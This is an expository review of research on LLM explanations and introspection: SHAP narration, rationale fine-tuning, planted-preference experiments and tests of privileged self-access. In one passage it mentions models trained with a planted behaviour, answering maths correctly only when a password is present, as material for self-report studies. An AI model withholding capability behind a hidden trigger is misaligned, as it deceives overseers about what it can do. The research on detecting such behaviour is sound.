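In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot of this kind for batteries. CatBoost, a tree model, predicts how worn a battery is, and a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B answers questions about the prediction. They trained Llama on texts about SHAP and batteries, then on a summary of the SHAP patterns in their data. Finally, they trained it on questions with correct answers, along with the 20 most important features and their SHAP values. This step cut the loss on a separate set of questions from 2.31 to 1.12.

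The loss depends on both the wording and the facts of the reference answers. In a survey of 61 people, the fine-tuned chatbot's explanation scored better for clarity than a SHAP chart or the untuned chatbot's explanation. Everyone saw the three in the same order, with the fine-tuned chatbot last, so familiarity with the example may have raised its score. Neither the loss nor the survey measures how often the chatbot described the SHAP values correctly, and Bokstaller and colleagues report that it sometimes hallucinated.

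A language model can reverse the meaning of the scores in its prompt. Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned, combined SHAP and LIME scores for a loan application and asked it to explain the risk in two or three sentences. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model predicted a 94% probability of default. The loan amount had by far the largest score, +0.33, but Phi-2 didn't mention it. It wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture raised the risk, although all three had negative scores, meaning they lowered the predicted risk.

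Pratama and Tseng suggest that general associations Phi-2 had learned about lending overrode the scores. This could explain the error about the venture but not the one about income, because the association they describe is between high income and lower risk. Phi-2 may have presented everything it mentioned as a reason for the high risk. A single case can't establish the cause or the error rate. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the narrative names only supplied features, includes the most important one and correctly states whether each raises or lowers the risk. If a narrative fails, the lender can use a fixed template instead.

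Fine-tuned models also have trouble with the direction of a factor's effect. In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026) generated narratives about mortgages from the US company Freddie Mac, using fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek R1 70B, and Gemini 2.5 without fine-tuning. The narratives named the influential factors reliably but were less reliable about whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. Their faithfulness to the evidence depended more on the prediction and explanation methods that supplied it than on which language model wrote the text, so better evidence may help more than a better language model. The study can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because it didn't compare tuned and untuned versions of the same model.

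### Copying a ranking and working one out

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether language models can copy a feature ranking and whether they can infer one. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost on LendingClub loans with 24 features. For each of 500 test loans, they ranked the features by SHAP value for XGBoost, and by coefficient times feature value for the logistic regression. They then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without fine-tuning them.

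In the copying test, the prompt listed the features from most to least important, and the model had to reproduce that order exactly. The three models made one mistake in 3,000 answers, when Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name.

In the inference test, the prompt included the application and the predicted probability of default but not the ranking. The models had to name the four most important features, with either no solved examples or two. The table shows the average share of the correct top four that each model found, first without examples and then with them.

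| Language model | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.23 → 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would give a score of 0.17. Without examples, GPT-4-turbo was only slightly better than chance, and Claude and Gemini were well below chance on the logistic regression. They probably named the usual credit factors, while the regression's largest contributions came from other features.

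Redundant features also lowered the scores. The data include a lowest and a highest credit score for each applicant, and the two are four points apart in every application that Geng and colleagues reproduce. These two features take the top two places in one of their rankings. A language model that mentioned the credit score only once would miss one of them, even though it had identified the right factor.

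The two examples helped most with the logistic regression, perhaps because the language models could reuse features from the example answers. A researcher could test this by scoring a fixed list of the features that most often appear in the top four. If the list matched GPT-4-turbo's score of 0.52, the examples would have taught the model only which features are usually important, not which ones mattered for the individual applicant.

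The copying test shows that language models can transcribe a list accurately. A model that copied perfectly would have agreed just as well with a scrambled ranking, and Geng and colleagues propose testing this in the future. The ranking also showed which features mattered to XGBoost or the logistic regression. The language models had made no prediction about the loan, so they had no reasoning of their own to describe.

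The same is true of a model fine-tuned to narrate SHAP reports. Llama can learn to write that heat shortened a battery's life whenever the prompt contains a negative SHAP value for temperature, but this training rewards only accurate descriptions of CatBoost, the model those values explain. If a user then asks Llama to predict the battery's condition and explain its own prediction, the prompt contains no SHAP values to describe.

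### Training on written rationales

A developer could instead train one model to predict and explain together, hoping that learning the reasons will improve its predictions. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, tested this by using health records to predict dementia within five years. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either to give only the label or to write a rationale and then the label. A language model had written the training rationales after seeing the patient's record and the correct label.

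The experiment covered 504 configurations, which varied the rationale format, amount of training data, learning rate, model and method of generating the output. ROC-AUC averaged 0.734 with labels alone, 0.604 with free-form rationales and 0.592 with step-by-step rationales. Su and colleagues tested each of 72 trained models with seven output methods, so the 504 results aren't independent and the very small p-values overstate the certainty. The gap is still large, and the best configuration with rationales reached 0.698, below the median of 0.755 for labels alone.

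Poor rationales don't seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the patient's record. When the researchers added five worked examples with rationales to the prompts of untuned models, the average ROC-AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.648. A further experiment with the free-form rationales showed that the order of the training text mattered more.

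| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Su and colleagues attribute the loss to training on rationales whose writer already had the answer. The rationale comes before the label, so the model can infer the label from the rationale and learn less from the patient's record. For a new patient, the model has to write the rationale without the answer, and any error in it can lead to a wrong prediction. If the label comes first, the prediction depends directly on the record.

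Rationales also changed which conditions were linked to a high predicted risk. In the best label-only model, patients with a history of delirium had risk scores 0.556 higher on average than patients without one. In the best rationale model, the conditions most strongly linked to high scores included corneal disorders and duodenal ulcers, which Su and colleagues regard as signs of poor general health. These are differences between groups of patients, not SHAP values, but they suggest that adding rationales to training can change what a model relies on.

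The simplest precaution is to put the answer before the explanation. That order also suits training on a model's own attributions, since SHAP can explain only an output that already exists. The evidence for putting the answer first comes from one disease and two fairly small models. For cardiovascular disease, Su and colleagues compared only labels alone and rationales first, with one training run each. ROC-AUC was 0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with rationales first.

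Putting the label first protects accuracy, but it doesn't make the explanations faithful. The training rationales explain why a patient's history fits a diagnosis of dementia, or the lack of one. A model trained on them could cite a patient's stroke because strokes are a known risk factor, even if deleting the stroke from the record wouldn't change the model's prediction.

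## Experiments in which the decision weights are known

Researchers can't easily check whether a stroke in a patient's record influenced a model's prediction of dementia, because nobody chose how much weight the model should give it. They can instead choose a weight for every input, train the model on decisions that follow those weights, and then ask it how much each input counted. They can compare its answer with the weights they chose, so they depend much less on a disputed attribution method.

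Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, applied this design to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They compared each model's stated weights with the weights they estimated from its choices. They didn't compute SHAP values, but in decisions of this kind those follow directly from the weights.

### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

The design builds on earlier work about what models can report about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. After both Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o were trained on Llama's behaviour, Llama predicted that behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8% of the time. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards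 the new behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

Llama's advantage may not mean that it can inspect itself. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute its answer internally and then report the feature in question. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict its own outputs better because the two models differ in their training. Even a perfect prediction of an answer does not show which inputs led to it.

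In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then report which tendency they had, although the training text never described it. Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from this work. However, "risk-seeking" is a broad label, whereas a feature-importance method gives a number for each input.

### Random preferences for 100 characters

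Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. To score an option, they rescaled each attribute to its range, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results. The character chose the option with the higher score.

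The training data consisted of 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, and never mentioned the weights. This is label fine-tuning, with the chosen option as the label. The researchers then gave each model 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights it had learned with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \beta_i d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

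Here *d* is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, as a share of that attribute's range, and *β* is the learned weight. The constant *β*₀ accounts for any tendency to pick A regardless of the attributes. The learned weights correlated with the planted ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

To get self-explanations, the researchers showed the model two options in a new conversation and asked it to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating its decision. They averaged the answers to ten such prompts for each character. The model never saw its own choices, so it couldn't infer the weights from them. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untuned models' reports correlated with the same learned weights at only .10 and −.01, so general ideas about what people want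 in a condo can't explain the result.

Each set of five learned weights is estimated from only 50 choices, and noise in these estimates lowers their correlation with the reports, but it can't account for most of the gap between .54 and a perfect correlation. The weights estimated for GPT-4o correlated with the planted weights at .84, so if the noise is random, removing it would raise the correlation with the reports to at most .54/.84, or about .64.

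### Training on accurate reports

The researchers next fine-tuned the same models on 50 of the 100 characters, using one example per character that paired the report prompt with a correct report of the planted weights. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

A further experiment tested whether this training also helped the models report preferences that no one had planted. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, who didn't appear in any training data, and these choices gave an estimate of the weights that the models used by default. The table gives the correlations between those weights and the models' reports, before and after training on the correct reports for all 100 original characters.

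| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and planted weights | .84 | .87 |
| Untuned model's reports and tuned model's learned weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports and learned weights, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports and learned weights, after also training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reports and default weights for new characters, before → after training on reports | .46 → .71 | .40 → .70 |

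Training on reports raised the accuracy of reports about other characters. The 95% interval for the improvement across both models is .16 to .29. Plunkett and colleagues note that people describing their own weights reach about .80 at best.

It is less clear that training on choices improved the agreement between reports and weights. The correlations of .10 and −.01 compare one model's reports with another model's weights, so they don't measure how well GPT-4o described itself before fine-tuning. The figures for new characters are a better guide. On preferences that the training hadn't touched, the reports correlated with the weights at .46 and .40, not far below the .54 and .50 for planted preferences. The 5,000 choices gave the models new preferences and the reports largely reflected them, but agreement may have been about as high before training.

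The second round of training used the planted weights as the correct answers, although the most accurate report would have given the learned ones. The researchers chose the planted weights because a model's departures from them probably came from common sense, such as a preference for larger condos, and they didn't want to train the models merely to report those departures. But a model that recited the planted weights perfectly would score .84 or .87 without any information about where its own choices differed from them. A researcher could check whether the reports follow the learned or the planted weights on the attributes where the two differ most.

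The training may also have taught the models how to interpret the question. Someone who hates noise might write +80 to mean that it mattered a lot, when the scoring requires −80. If a model always wrote positive numbers, its answers would have a correlation near zero with weights of random sign, even if it got the sizes right. Fifty examples containing negative numbers would correct that misunderstanding. Reporting the accuracy of signs and sizes separately would show how much of the gain came from this correction.

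Common sense may explain the accurate reports for the new characters, as it may have for the general questions about loan features. One could test this by checking whether GPT-4o-mini describes GPT-4o's default weights as well as GPT-4o does.

*Introspection Adapters (2026)* extends training on reports to many models at once. Each model has a known planted behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. A single LoRA adapter, trained across these models, makes each one describe its own behaviour. The adapter is tested on models left out of that training.

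### Larger models and longer training

OpenAI's models are closed, so outside researchers could not examine how training changed them internally. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment on open models, training five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on choices alone. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between learned and planted weights.

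Before training, every model above 0.6 billion parameters described its preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences lowered the agreement between choices and reports, and it began to recover only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

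With better training settings, the largest model eventually reported its weights very accurately, but only long after it had learned to make good choices. At checkpoint 1,000, its learned weights correlated with the planted ones at .82, while its reports correlated with its learned weights at .25. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83. Each figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each character, so the .83 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's .54. Results for Gemma 4 also depended on model size. Of 15 training runs, only some of those with the 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In those runs, unlike with the first model, the reports didn't lag behind the choices.

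Model size and training length may therefore help explain why fine-tuning much smaller models on text-classification labels did not make them better at naming important words. Anyone who stopped the experiment at checkpoint 1,000 would have concluded that training a model on choices leaves it unable to describe them.

Atkinson and colleagues also switched off the fine-tuned layers one after another and found that the accurate checkpoint stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. Results from Qwen3-14B support this. Its reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help, so training fewer weights can't explain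 the improvement. A lender could try training only the early layers when fine-tuning on loan records, though no one appears to have tested this on real data.

The researchers then measured whether a model used the same parts of its adapter to make choices and to report on them. They scored each part's importance for both tasks and calculated the similarity of the two sets of scores, where 1 means an identical pattern. Over 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. Unlike SHAP values and other input attributions, these scores concern the network's weights. The two groups overlapped too much for the measure to show whether an individual model's reports were accurate. Still, this is the best evidence so far that accurate reports and choices can have a common source.

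### Accurate reports without introspection

A report can be correct without coming from the process it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, raise this problem for their own experiment and for the one by Betley and colleagues. Training on Macbeth's choices might produce a tendency to choose low ceilings and, separately, a stored fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The report would then be accurate because the tendency and the stored fact came from the same training data. If the tendency later changed, the stored fact could remain, and the report would be wrong.

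*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs (2025)* found that a single steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity, was enough to reproduce the self-descriptions. This makes a simple mechanism more plausible for broad tendencies. A vector for risk could make a model both gamble and call itself bold, without the model examining its choices. It is harder to see how one vector could supply five separate numbers for each of 100 characters.

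Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on what they describe by changing the thing described and checking whether the reports change too. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with much simpler targets than decision weights, including the activity of a single neuron. They fine-tuned small models, mainly with one or two billion parameters, on correct reports of the target's value. The reports matched the natural values well, but when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers.

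Training on replaced values as well as natural ones fixed most of the problem, but the improvement didn't carry over to neurons or layers outside the training data. A neuron's activity is very different from a preference for low ceilings, but the result still weakens the evidence that GPT-4o's rise from .54 to .74 reflects better introspection. Training on correct reports can raise accuracy without making the reports depend on the thing reported. A follow-up could train GPT-4o on new choices that reverse Macbeth's preferences and ask for the weights again. If it still gave the old weights, its answers would be coming from a stored description.

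Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but argue that stored self-knowledge could explain it. They add that anyone who can sample a model's choices can estimate its decision weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. This matters under the stricter definition in Song, Lederman and colleagues' *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which requires a model's report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with the same computation or less.

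A lender may not care about the mechanism. A stored description is useful as long as it is accurate, although the lender would have to check it again after every round of fine-tuning. With five attributes and a linear rule, a regression on the choices finds the weights more dependably than asking the model does. Self-reports would be more valuable for decisions too rare or complicated for a regression, but their accuracy is also harder to test in those cases.

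### From general weights to a single choice

The weights in these experiments describe a character's general preferences, so they differ from the SHAP values for one prediction, even in the simplest model. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as in the logistic regression on LendingClub loans. Lundberg and Lee give this formula, as does *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). The formula holds because learning a feature's value shifts the output by the same amount whichever features are already known, so averaging over the orders in which features are learned doesn't change the result.

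In the choice experiments, the features are the differences *d* between the two options' attributes, which average zero if both options come from the same distribution. Each attribute's SHAP value for the log-odds of choosing A is therefore its weight times its *d*. This is only approximate for the probability of choosing A, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 1.

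Suppose Macbeth has the invented weights below and is choosing between two condos.

| Attribute | Weight | Difference, A minus B | Contribution to choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +100 | +0.02 | +2 |
| Walkability | +60 | −0.10 | −6 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | −0.70 | +28 |
| Natural light | +30 | +0.10 | +3 |
| Building age | −20 | +0.50 | −10 |

The contributions add up to +17, so Macbeth picks A. A model that has learned the weights perfectly might still generate the explanation that floor area mattered most, which would be wrong for this choice because the condos are almost the same size. If they were exactly the same size, the total would be +15 and Macbeth would still pick A. If their ceilings were equally high, the total would be −11 and Macbeth would pick B. Kendall's τ between the weights and the contributions, each ranked by magnitude, is −0.4.

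The difference disappears when averaged over many choices. Atkinson and colleagues drew every attribute evenly from its range, so the average gap between two options is a third of the range for each attribute. The average absolute SHAP value is then a third of the absolute weight, so both measures rank the attributes in the same order. An accurate report of a model's weights would therefore match SHAP's overall ranking of the attributes.

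The researchers show the model two particular options and ask how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but they score the answer against the general weights. A model that answered every prompt with the exact SHAP values for that pair of options would score about zero, because the differences between options are positive as often as negative and its ten answers would tend to cancel when averaged. The experiments show that models can describe a policy, but they leave open whether models can explain a single decision, which is what a declined loan applicant needs.

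People's accounts of their own judgements show a similar gap. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* studied people rating AI responses and found that their general priorities and their reasons for a particular choice reflected different things. The reasons followed how well people thought a response had done on the attributes they named.

Outside these experiments, models also use cues that nobody planted, and their explanations may leave these cues out. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend? (2026)* compared several models' stated reasons for recommending hotels with the importance of each attribute estimated from their choices. The rank correlations ranged from .59 to .85, a fairly good match overall. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the estimated importance and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand appeared in 55% of one model's reasons but accounted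 for only 2.0% of the estimated importance. If a hotel narrowly won because it came first in the list, the model's explanation would almost certainly leave that out.

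## Supervised training on explanations derived from attributions

Plunkett and colleagues could train models on correct reports because they had chosen the weights themselves. Nobody knows the true weights behind a model's predictions on ordinary text or loan records, so researchers need another source of training explanations. Doi and colleagues used an attribution method to find the word in each text that most affected the model's prediction, then fine-tuned the model to give an explanation based on that word.

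### From an attribution to a training example

The method is word erasure. If the model predicts the label *ŷ* for a text *x*, the influence of a word *w* is

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here *x*₋w is the same text with *w* replaced by the word "REDACTED". The researchers calculated the influence of every word and chose the word with the highest. One of their examples is the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative. The probabilities below are invented.

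| Hidden word | Probability of "negative" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | – |
| I | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| waking | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| up | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| early | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The researchers used the chosen word to create three styles of explanation. In the attribution style, the model names the most important word, so the correct answer is "hate". In the redaction style, it copies out the sentence with "hate" hidden. In the counterfactual style, it changes one word so that the prediction changes. To create the counterfactual examples, the researchers asked the model for a word that would fit the gap and give a high probability to the label it had ranked second. This could produce "I love waking up early".

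Each training example is a short conversation that contains the text, the model's own prediction, a request for an explanation and the constructed explanation. The training loss covers only the explanation. The conversation includes the model's prediction even when it is wrong, so the explanation is about what the model did and not about the correct label.

An erasure score corresponds to only one term of the Shapley formula, the change in output when a feature becomes known after all the others. For a loan application with 21 features, erasure therefore needs only 22 runs of the model, compared with about 440 for the SHAP estimates of AlMarri and colleagues. But erasure can miss features that duplicate each other. If a lender hides a loan's grade, the model can still infer it from the sub-grade, and the grade retains most of the information in a hidden sub-grade. Both features could get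 low scores even if the prediction depends mainly on the lender's risk assessment, and a model trained on these scores would learn to leave that assessment out of its explanations.

### The label-only control

Doi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a Llama 2 model tuned to follow instructions. The models classified tweets as positive or negative (Sentiment140), judged whether one sentence implied another (SNLI) and sorted news headlines into four topics (AGNews). For each task and style, they mixed 50,000 constructed explanations with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original instruction data so that the models wouldn't lose their other skills. As a control, they trained other models on the correct labels for the same tasks, without explanations.

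Doi and colleagues scored the explanations with a self-consistency check from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* The model first classifies a text and explains its answer. The researcher then edits the text as the explanation indicates and has the model classify it again in a new conversation. The explanation passes if the prediction changes. In the same conversation, the model might change its answer only because it had already been asked for a different one. A model could pass by hiding the whole text, so they mainly scored explanations that named, hid or changed exactly one word.

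The table shows the share of attribution-style explanations that passed.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 7B | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.300 |
| Tweets | 13B | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| Sentence pairs | 7B | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.457 |
| Sentence pairs | 13B | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.299 |
| Headlines | 7B | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| Headlines | 13B | 0.185 | 0.099 | 0.281 |

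On the tweets, label training made almost no difference, while explanation training more than doubled the 7B model's score. Across all three styles, explanation training raised the score in 15 of 18 cases.

The trained model's score of 0.300 is close to the highest possible. With only two labels, if hiding any single word changes the prediction, hiding the most influential word does too. The constructed explanations for the 7B model scored 0.342 on a sample of 1,000 tweets, so no one-word answer could pass for about two thirds of tweets. The trained model therefore reached about 88% of the maximum, up from 35% before training. These percentages are approximate because the scores come from different tweets and training also changed the model's predictions.

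The maximum is low partly because the model had to answer "positive" or "negative". Madsen and colleagues also allowed "unknown", a sensible answer to "I REDACTED waking up early". Without that option, an explanation that names "hate" fails if the model still leans towards "negative" after the word is redacted, even if "hate" was the main reason for the original answer.

The control shows that more practice with the tasks wasn't enough to improve the explanations. It doesn't show whether the constructed explanations had to be correct, since any training on one-word answers might have helped the models respond to the request. Zhou and colleagues' test with shuffled statements suggests that correctness does matter. Training on correct statements raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on information that influenced the answer and on information that didn't, from 0.49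 to 0.86. Training on shuffled statements left it at the chance level of 0.50.

### Exceptions and excluded answers

Explanation training lowered three of the 18 scores. The 7B model's attribution score on headlines fell from 0.248 to 0.199, although the model trained on labels scored even lower. On the sentence pairs, the 13B model's redaction score fell from 0.317 to 0.306 and its counterfactual score fell from 0.243 to 0.192.

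The two declines on sentence pairs probably result from how Doi and colleagues selected answers. They excluded any explanation that broke the rules, for example by changing two words. The untrained 13B model followed the rules for only 685 redactions and 536 counterfactuals out of about 5,000 each, compared with 4,983 and 4,874 after training. If excluded answers counted as failures, training would have raised the redaction score from 4% to 31% and the counterfactual score from 3% to 19%, though some of that gain would come from the model following instructions better.

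Excluded answers can't explain the decline on headlines, because most answers followed the rules both before and after training. But the model's predictions changed substantially. Doi and colleagues' figures show that attribution training cut the 7B model's accuracy on headlines from 75.0% to 53.2%, although they report no significant drop in classification accuracy. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, though its explanation score rose.

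These changes make all the scores harder to interpret. As in the experiment by Fayyaz and colleagues, more explanations may pass simply because the model's predictions have become easier to change. Doi and colleagues don't report flip rates for random words, which would help to separate this effect from an improvement in the explanations.

### Longer explanations, new tasks and other styles

Explanation training also helped when the models could name any number of words. On the tweets, the 7B model's attribution score rose from 0.216 to 0.451 and the 13B model's from 0.234 to 0.435. Naming more words makes a change in the prediction more likely, so Doi and colleagues also compared explanations with the same number of words, from one to five. Only the attribution style improved consistently in that comparison.

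The attribution style also transferred best to tasks that weren't in the training data. After training on tweets, the 13B model's score rose by 0.072 on the sentence pairs and 0.044 on the headlines, compared with gains of 0.122 and 0.096 after training on those tasks directly. Models trained on redactions or counterfactuals did poorly on new tasks.

Fine-tuning may help larger models less. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between model size and how often a model's counterfactuals changed its own prediction. The Tulu-2 models are small and date from 2023, so they had more room to improve.

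### Is the test circular?

Doi and colleagues hid words both to choose the training explanations and to score the results. A model that reproduced the training method perfectly on new texts would get the highest possible score in the attribution style, whether or not hiding words is a good way to find out what matters. The higher scores show that the model learned to predict the effect of hiding words in texts it hadn't seen, but not that its explanations would agree better with SHAP values or with gradient methods, which often disagree with each other.

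Madsen and colleagues suggested reducing this problem by training a model on one style of explanation and testing it on the others. They found that without such training, a model's faithfulness depended heavily on the style and the task. For example, Llama-2-70B's counterfactuals were faithful only on film reviews, and its lists of important words only on two other datasets.

Doi and colleagues ran this test and found improvements across styles. The 13B model trained to name important words in tweets also got better at redacting them and at writing counterfactuals. The redaction result does little to answer the objection, because redaction also hides words. The counterfactual result is more informative, because the model can replace a word and leave a natural sentence that the erasure method never produced.

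But the counterfactual test is often close to hiding a word, which is how the training explanations were chosen. Doi and colleagues list the most frequent edits in the successful counterfactuals from the model trained to name words in tweets, and the first entry is a deletion. If the model deletes "hate" from a sentence, for example, that is almost the same as hiding the word.

Counterfactuals that add or replace words have a different weakness. Suppose a model labels "Monday morning meeting" negative because of "Monday". Adding "great" could change the label to positive without revealing anything about the role of "Monday". A model can therefore write successful counterfactuals by using positive-sounding words, even if it can't identify which words determined its original prediction.

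The number of usable answers also limits the evidence. After attribution training on tweets, the 13B model wrote 1,069 counterfactuals that followed the rules, out of 5,000. It wrote 1,072 before training, so a change in that number doesn't explain the higher score. Some other combinations of task and style had fewer than 50 usable answers. On headlines, the 13B model trained on attributions and the one trained on counterfactuals each wrote only one usable redaction.

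Doi and colleagues argue that the models had not merely learned tricks that suit the test, because the model trained on tweets named different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Microsoft" for headlines. However, a model that named the word most typical of each label would do the same, so transfer to counterfactuals only partly answers the circularity objection. A comparison with SHAP values for the trained model would be a stronger test.

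### Do models explain themselves better than other models do?

Even a test that wasn't circular might not show that a model had learned anything about itself. The word "hate" would probably influence almost any model that classifies tweets, so training could teach a model only which words usually matter. To check, a researcher can train two models to explain the behaviour of one of them, much as Binder and colleagues did with predictions. If the model being explained does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that the other model lacks.

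Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran this comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a hint added, then removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They worded the hint differently for each model so that the answer changed in roughly half the cases. For Qwen, the hint was "The answer is B" or the same sentence with another letter.

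Next, they fine-tuned both models to predict these results. Given the question and the hint, the model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the answer would then be. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which both predictions were right.

| Model whose answers are explained | Qwen as explainer | Llama as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
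| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. A difference in general ability can't explain this pattern in the table, because the more able model would then have predicted both models' answers better. Before training, Qwen got only 8.9% of its own cases right and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

Li and colleagues also found an advantage when models predicted the effects of changes to their internal activity. Qwen was right about itself in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama. The third task was to describe what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity represent, and the closely related Llama-3-8B did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations, which closely related models can share.

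The hint results have the same simpler explanation as those of Binder and colleagues. Qwen can work out its usual answer and report it without examining the hint's effect, while Llama sometimes arrives at a different answer. This ability would still be useful, but it could be harder to apply to a loan application, where the model would have to estimate the effect of removing each of 21 features.

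Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on a broader set of questions. An automated system searched for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, and tested which edits to the prompt changed it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and the error almost disappeared when the system renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers used nearly 24,000 examples to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour of one of the two models. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well.

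Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models need more training data before it appears on varied questions. A model can also work out its answer to a multiple-choice question more easily than it can predict a long response to an edited prompt, so the difference between the studies fits the simpler explanation of the hint results.

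Other evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that untrained models' self-explanations helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

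### Explanations that go out of date

Li and colleagues trained a copy of each model to explain the original, which stayed fixed. A lender would want the trained model to explain its own current predictions, which may differ from the predictions that the training explanations described.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that training on explanations of a model's old behaviour could still teach it to explain its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original answers and added a penalty that kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, though some changed anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better.

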